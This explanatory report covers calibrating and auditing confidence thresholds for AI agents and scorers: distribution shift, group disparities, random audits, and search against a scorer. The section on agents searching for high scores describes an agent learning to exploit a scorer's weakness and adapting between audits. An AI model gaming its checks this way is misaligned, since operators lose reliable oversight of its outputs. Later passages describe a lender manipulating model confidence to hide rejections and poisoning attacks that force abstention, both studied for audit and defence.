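Suppose the company's break-even probability is 0.65, so it accepts groups 1 to 3. That gives 800 orders with a hit rate of 85% and a net benefit of 0.457. Then the scorer gets worse, and half the scores are 0.1 too high and half are 0.1 too low. Half of group 3 now scores 0.60 and misses the cut-off, while no order from group 4 reaches it. The company accepts 700 orders and the hit rate rises to 87.1%, but net benefit falls to 0.443 because the orders it lost were worth accepting. Lu and Smits prove that larger errors can never raise this kind of total, which sums each accepted case's true value minus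 the cut-off. If true quality and errors are independent and normally distributed, larger errors can raise the average quality of accepted cases only when an error-free score would accept more than about 80% of all cases, so this mostly happens with lenient thresholds.

Researchers have tested language models under such changes for several years. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early example from 2020, in which Kamath and colleagues studied question answering on unfamiliar kinds of questions. They trained a separate model to predict errors, using examples from both familiar and unfamiliar sources.

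*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to models that choose from a list of options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. Thresholds were calibrated on ordinary data plus two practice shifts, then tested in ten new environments. These included unfamiliar subjects, changes in how often each option was the right answer, requests that fitted none of the options, and reworded or reordered lists. The error limit was 10%, and each threshold had to pass an exact binomial test at 90% confidence.

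| Method | Tests over the limit, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Learned error score, certified threshold | 3 to 5 |
| Highest option probability, certified threshold | 5 to 15 |
| Conformal prediction sets, answering only when one option remains | 9 to 14 |

If nothing had changed since calibration, a certified threshold should exceed its limit in fewer than three of 27 tests on average. Thresholds on the learned score came close to that rate, while those on the model's own highest probability did much worse in some cases. The learned score combines several signals, including the gap between the two most likely options. Saeed and colleagues left out the distance between a new input and the calibration data, because unfamiliar inputs were sometimes easy and the models sometimes gave confident wrong answers to familiar-looking ones. The models had only 0.6 to about 4 billion parameters. No certificate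 covers a shift that the calibration data don't represent.

An operator can also monitor for the shift itself. Saeed and colleagues compared how often the model chose each option in the last 50 decisions with how often it had done so before. This test detected 95% to 99% of changes in the frequency of the right answers, which detectors based on confidence or on the inputs had missed. After an alarm, their system switches to the stricter of two certified thresholds. The purchasing company could compare the share of orders going to each supplier in the same way. But the company would have to check results to detect the renumbered catalogue, because the agent would choose the same suppliers as before and be wrong more often.

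A new version of the agent or scorer also needs its own calibration, even if its average accuracy has improved. Saeed and colleagues keep an update only if it gives significantly more right answers on new cases and loses at most five percentage points on old ones, and then they certify a new threshold. This caution can reduce performance. Their system beat every other updating method they tried on the 0.6-billion-parameter model but finished 0.4 to 1.4 points behind them on the 4-billion-parameter one.

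### When the average hides a group

A threshold can also meet its limit overall but fail for one kind of case. Suppose 200 of the company's 1,000 original orders are for technical parts and the rest are for office goods. The scores are calibrated over all orders, but the agent is often too confident about part numbers that belong to an older machine.

| | Office goods | Technical parts | All orders |
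|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Hit rate, all orders | 78.8% | 65% | 76% |
| Orders accepted at 0.80 | 520 | 80 | 600 |
| Hit rate, accepted orders | 94.6% | 60% | 90% |
| Accepted hits minus four times accepted misses | 380 | −80 | 300 |

The threshold raises the overall hit rate by 14 percentage points but lowers it by five points for technical parts. The gap between the two kinds of order grows from 14 points to 35.

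In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in real classifiers. They used five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which a model can learn a misleading shortcut. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients.

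Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers abstained more. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accepting only half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell. On the other three datasets, accuracy in that group rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

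Jones and colleagues tested whether the thresholds themselves were to blame by comparing each classifier with a hypothetical one that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, regardless of group. In the purchasing example, the hypothetical classifier would accept 71% of all hits and 25% of all misses, giving technical parts a hit rate of 84% instead of 60%. The real classifiers did substantially worse for the worst group than the hypothetical ones.

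The explanation uses the *margin*, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. A threshold τ removes every case with a margin between −τ and τ. What remains is a tail of confident right answers and a tail of confident wrong ones, and accuracy depends on their relative size. If margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 1 has these effects:

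| Average margin in the group | Accuracy without a threshold | Accuracy at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 62% | 71% |
| −0.3 | 38% | 29% |

Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, abstention removes right answers faster than wrong ones in a group whose accuracy starts below 50%. Accuracy on technical parts starts at 65%, so this result doesn't explain its decline, which comes from an unusually large number of confident mistakes. Jones and colleagues saw margins skewed in this way in two of the datasets where the worst group's accuracy rose and then fell.

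One remedy is to train the model to minimise its error on the worst group instead of its average error. In the experiments, this made the groups' accuracies similar before any abstention, and accuracy in the worst group rose consistently as the models abstained more. This training requires group labels, which an operator who rents a model usually can't use.

Such an operator can still set separate thresholds for different groups. If the company sends every technical order to the clerk, its net benefit rises from 0.300 to 0.380. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) certifies a threshold for each group and subgroup, such as difficult questions on one subject. When the mix of groups changed, the error rate under a single threshold exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials. With separate thresholds,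 two of the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions.

That protection reduced the accepted fraction by 22 to 37 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, a second question set, Llama-3.1-8B still slightly exceeded the limit in the worst group, and the other models abstained on every question. Salem and colleagues' default version also reuses calibration data between levels, so their exact proof applies only to a variant that splits the data.

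Thresholds are hard to certify for small groups. To certify with 95% confidence overall that violations are at most 2% in both of its groups, the company needs at least 183 accepted orders of each kind with no violations. It has only 80 accepted technical orders, so it can't certify a threshold for them even if none has a violation.

A threshold can also give groups equal accuracy while accepting different fractions of their cases. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that groups have the same accepted fraction at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of the group. In its tests on bird photographs, thresholding the gap between a model's top two scores made abstention more uneven across backgrounds than thresholding the top score alone. On a second image collection, neither score was better at every threshold.

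*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied systems that predict students' answers, with thresholds that withheld 20% of predictions. Abstention rates were 19% to 22% for each gender category, but 15% to 18% for students in Years 5 to 8 and 22% to 29% for those in Years 9 to 11. The paper does not treat the age difference as unfair, because no group had more abstentions than the difficulty of its questions warranted. Equal rates would require a separate threshold for each year group. The purchasing company accepts 65% of office orders and 40% of technical ones, but it should not equalise these rates, because accepting more technical orders would mean sending out more bad ones.

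### When nobody checks the accepted outputs

These problems can go unnoticed because the clerk sees only the 400 orders below the cut-off. Those contain 38 violations, and the clerk's records would look the same whether the 600 accepted orders contained nine violations or 27. Some accepted errors are discovered when an employee complains or an invoice arrives, but a prescription that does harm without obvious signs may never be traced to the agent.

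The company can find out by having the clerk check a random sample of accepted orders. The violation rate in that sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate among all accepted orders. Checking only orders that look suspicious would overstate the rate, and relying on complaints would miss errors that recipients don't notice.

The number of checks depends on how small a change the company needs to detect. Suppose a violation rate of 1% is acceptable and 3% is not:

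| Accepted orders checked | Raise the alarm at | Chance of missing a 3% rate | Chance of a false alarm at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 violations | 19% | 26% |
| 303 | 5 violations | 5% | 19% |
| 521 | 10 violations | 5% | 4% |

If the company accepts 600 orders a month and checks one in ten, it needs almost nine months to check 521 orders. By then, at the higher violation rate, it may have accepted more than 150 orders that violate a constraint. It should therefore check more orders in the first weeks after any change and fewer once the results are stable.

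Random checks don't have to be equally frequent everywhere. The company could check 10% of group 1 and 30% of group 2, where violations are more common. Each violation the clerk finds then stands for 1/π violations, where π is the chance that the clerk would check an order from that group:

estimated violations = sum of 1/πᵢ over the violations found

If 30 checks in group 1 find no violations and 90 checks in group 2 find two, the estimate is 2/0.3, or about 6.7 violations in 600 orders, a rate of 1.1%. Dividing two by 120 would give 1.7%, which is too high because group 2 is overrepresented in the sample.

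The company can use the same sample to keep the scorer calibrated. If it recalibrated using only the clerk's 400 rejected orders, it would have no data on scores above 0.80, where it accepts orders without checking them.

### When the agent searches for a high score

The calculations so far assume that the agent drafts one order and the scorer then scores it. But an agent might write 100 drafts and submit the one with the highest score. Even if the scorer's errors are random, this gives a bad order more chances to be accepted, as with the retries discussed earlier.

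The risk grows faster if the agent uses each score to improve the next draft. For example, if the scorer gives too much credit to orders that quote a delivery date, the agent can learn to add a date to every draft, and that one weakness then affects almost every request.

An experiment in alloy design shows how easily a search can move beyond the cases on which its scores were tested. In *From Phase Prediction to Phase Design* (2026), Peivaste and Belouettar searched for high-entropy alloys (those with at least four main elements) with a chosen crystal structure. A machine-learning model trained on experimental records estimated the probability of each structure. It predicted the structure correctly for 94.7% of held-out alloys, and its probabilities above 0.80 were well calibrated on them.

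Three methods then searched for compositions with a high predicted probability. Bayesian optimisation uses earlier scores to choose the next candidate, random search ignores them, and a language-model agent reasons about the chemistry between attempts. Each cell shows the best predicted probability, then the share of top proposals close to a known alloy with the right structure, both averaged over ten runs.

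| Target structure | Bayesian optimisation | Random search | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-centred cubic | 0.997 / 0.1% | 0.999 / 0% | 0.998 / 38% |
| Body-centred cubic | 1.000 / 0% | 0.990 / 0% | 0.952 / 18% |
| Mixture of the two | 0.953 / 0% | 0.591 / 0% | 0.906 / 38% |

A threshold of 0.95 would have accepted the best proposals from Bayesian optimisation for all three structures, but almost none were close to anything researchers had made. Random proposals were also much farther from known alloys, on average, than the agent's proposals.

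The table shows that calibration on known alloys gives no support for scores this far from them. It doesn't show that the high scores were wrong, because nobody made the proposed alloys. "Close" means similar in 13 calculated properties, such as average atomic radius. This measure also favors familiar designs, since an agent without the researchers' chemical guidance came close to known alloys more often, largely by proposing variants of famous ones. An operator could require both a high score and a minimum similarity to the calibration cases, although that would rule out some good new designs.

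*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) develops a theory of how to check scores under such a search. Let p be the share of all candidates that a scorer overrates by more than some tolerance. If a search draws N candidates independently and picks the one with the highest score, the chance that it picks an overrated one can be as high as 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as for retries. For p = 1% and N = 100, this is 63%. A check of randomly chosen candidates measures p, so a scorer can pass this check and still fail most of the time in use. To limit this failure rate to 1% at N = 100, p would have to be about 0.01%, and showing that with 95% confidence would take roughly 30,000 random checks without an error.

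Testing only the candidates that the scorer chooses takes far fewer tests. The auditor repeatedly draws 100 candidates, lets the scorer choose one, and tests that one. About 300 rounds without a failure are enough to certify a 1% limit. For the purchasing company, this means checking orders that the agent submits and the threshold accepts, rather than a random sample of all its drafts. The random audit described above already does this, as long as the agent searches as hard during the audit as it does afterwards.

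Ma and Zhao tested the theory on problems where they knew every true result, such as choosing the settings of a machine-learning program. Two scorers built the same way overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of randomly chosen candidates. When each picked the best of 1,000, one never chose an overrated candidate and the other always did. The worst-case formula therefore gives only an upper limit, and the actual outcome depends on whether the errors lie among the highest scores. An operator can't learn where the errors lie from a scorer's average accuracy or from the record of a similar scorer.

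An audit also stops being valid when the task changes. Ma and Zhao audited 12 scorers of neural-network designs with 120 checks each, then changed the image-recognition task that the designs had to perform. They repeated the audit for each scorer on two new tasks, using the same number of checks, and all 24 new certificates held. The operator should also repeat the audit after retraining the scorer or giving the agent more attempts.

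The results used for an audit must come from real checks. Ma and Zhao construct a case in which a system counts its scorer's predictions as measurements and always certifies the wrong candidate, because the predictions are compared only with themselves. The purchasing company would risk a similar error if it recorded every accepted order as a hit and trained the next scorer on those records. It can still use the scorer to choose which orders to check, since a bad choice wastes a check but doesn't corrupt the result.

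These experiments cover numerical design problems, and none involves a language-model agent that learns during use. The worst-case results should also apply to any search that picks the highest score from independent candidates, but an agent that adapts to its scorer could change the failure rate between audits.

### When someone manipulates the confidence

People can also exploit a threshold by deliberately lowering a model's confidence. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. It lowers the model's confidence for those applicants, labels them "uncertain" and sends them through a long review that many will abandon, while regulators see few rejections and an accurate model.

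The researchers trained models to be less confident about a chosen group while still giving the right answer. In a test on loan data, the group was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, who made up 2.2% of cases. Accuracy for the group was 93.6% before the manipulation and 93.7% afterwards, so an accuracy audit would not have detected the manipulation.

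A calibration check can detect the change, because the model is now right far more often than its confidence suggests. But the average calibration error rose only from 0.009 to 0.029, which would look good for an honest language model. In the confidence band with most of the affected applicants, the error was 0.114. Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose that an auditor check each band separately on a set of reference cases.

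A dishonest lender could give the auditor false confidence scores. To prevent this, the proposed check uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove the scores came from a particular model without revealing the model. On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per reference case for the loan model, but up to 333 seconds for the larger image models.

The check works only if the reference cases include the people affected. As the researchers removed more of these cases from the reference data, the manipulation became much harder to detect. A poor result doesn't prove bad intent, since models can be badly calibrated by accident. Outsiders may also have reasons to make a system abstain. Rabanser and colleagues cite Lorenz and colleagues (2023) on attackers who corrupt training data so that a system hands far more cases to people, which slows the service and raises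 its cost.

An organisation that reviews its withheld cases can run a simpler check by comparing, for each group, the model's confidence with how often it was right. If a model gives one group of applicants a confidence of 0.60 but is right about 94% of them, the threshold is withholding their cases for no good reason, whether or not anyone intended it.
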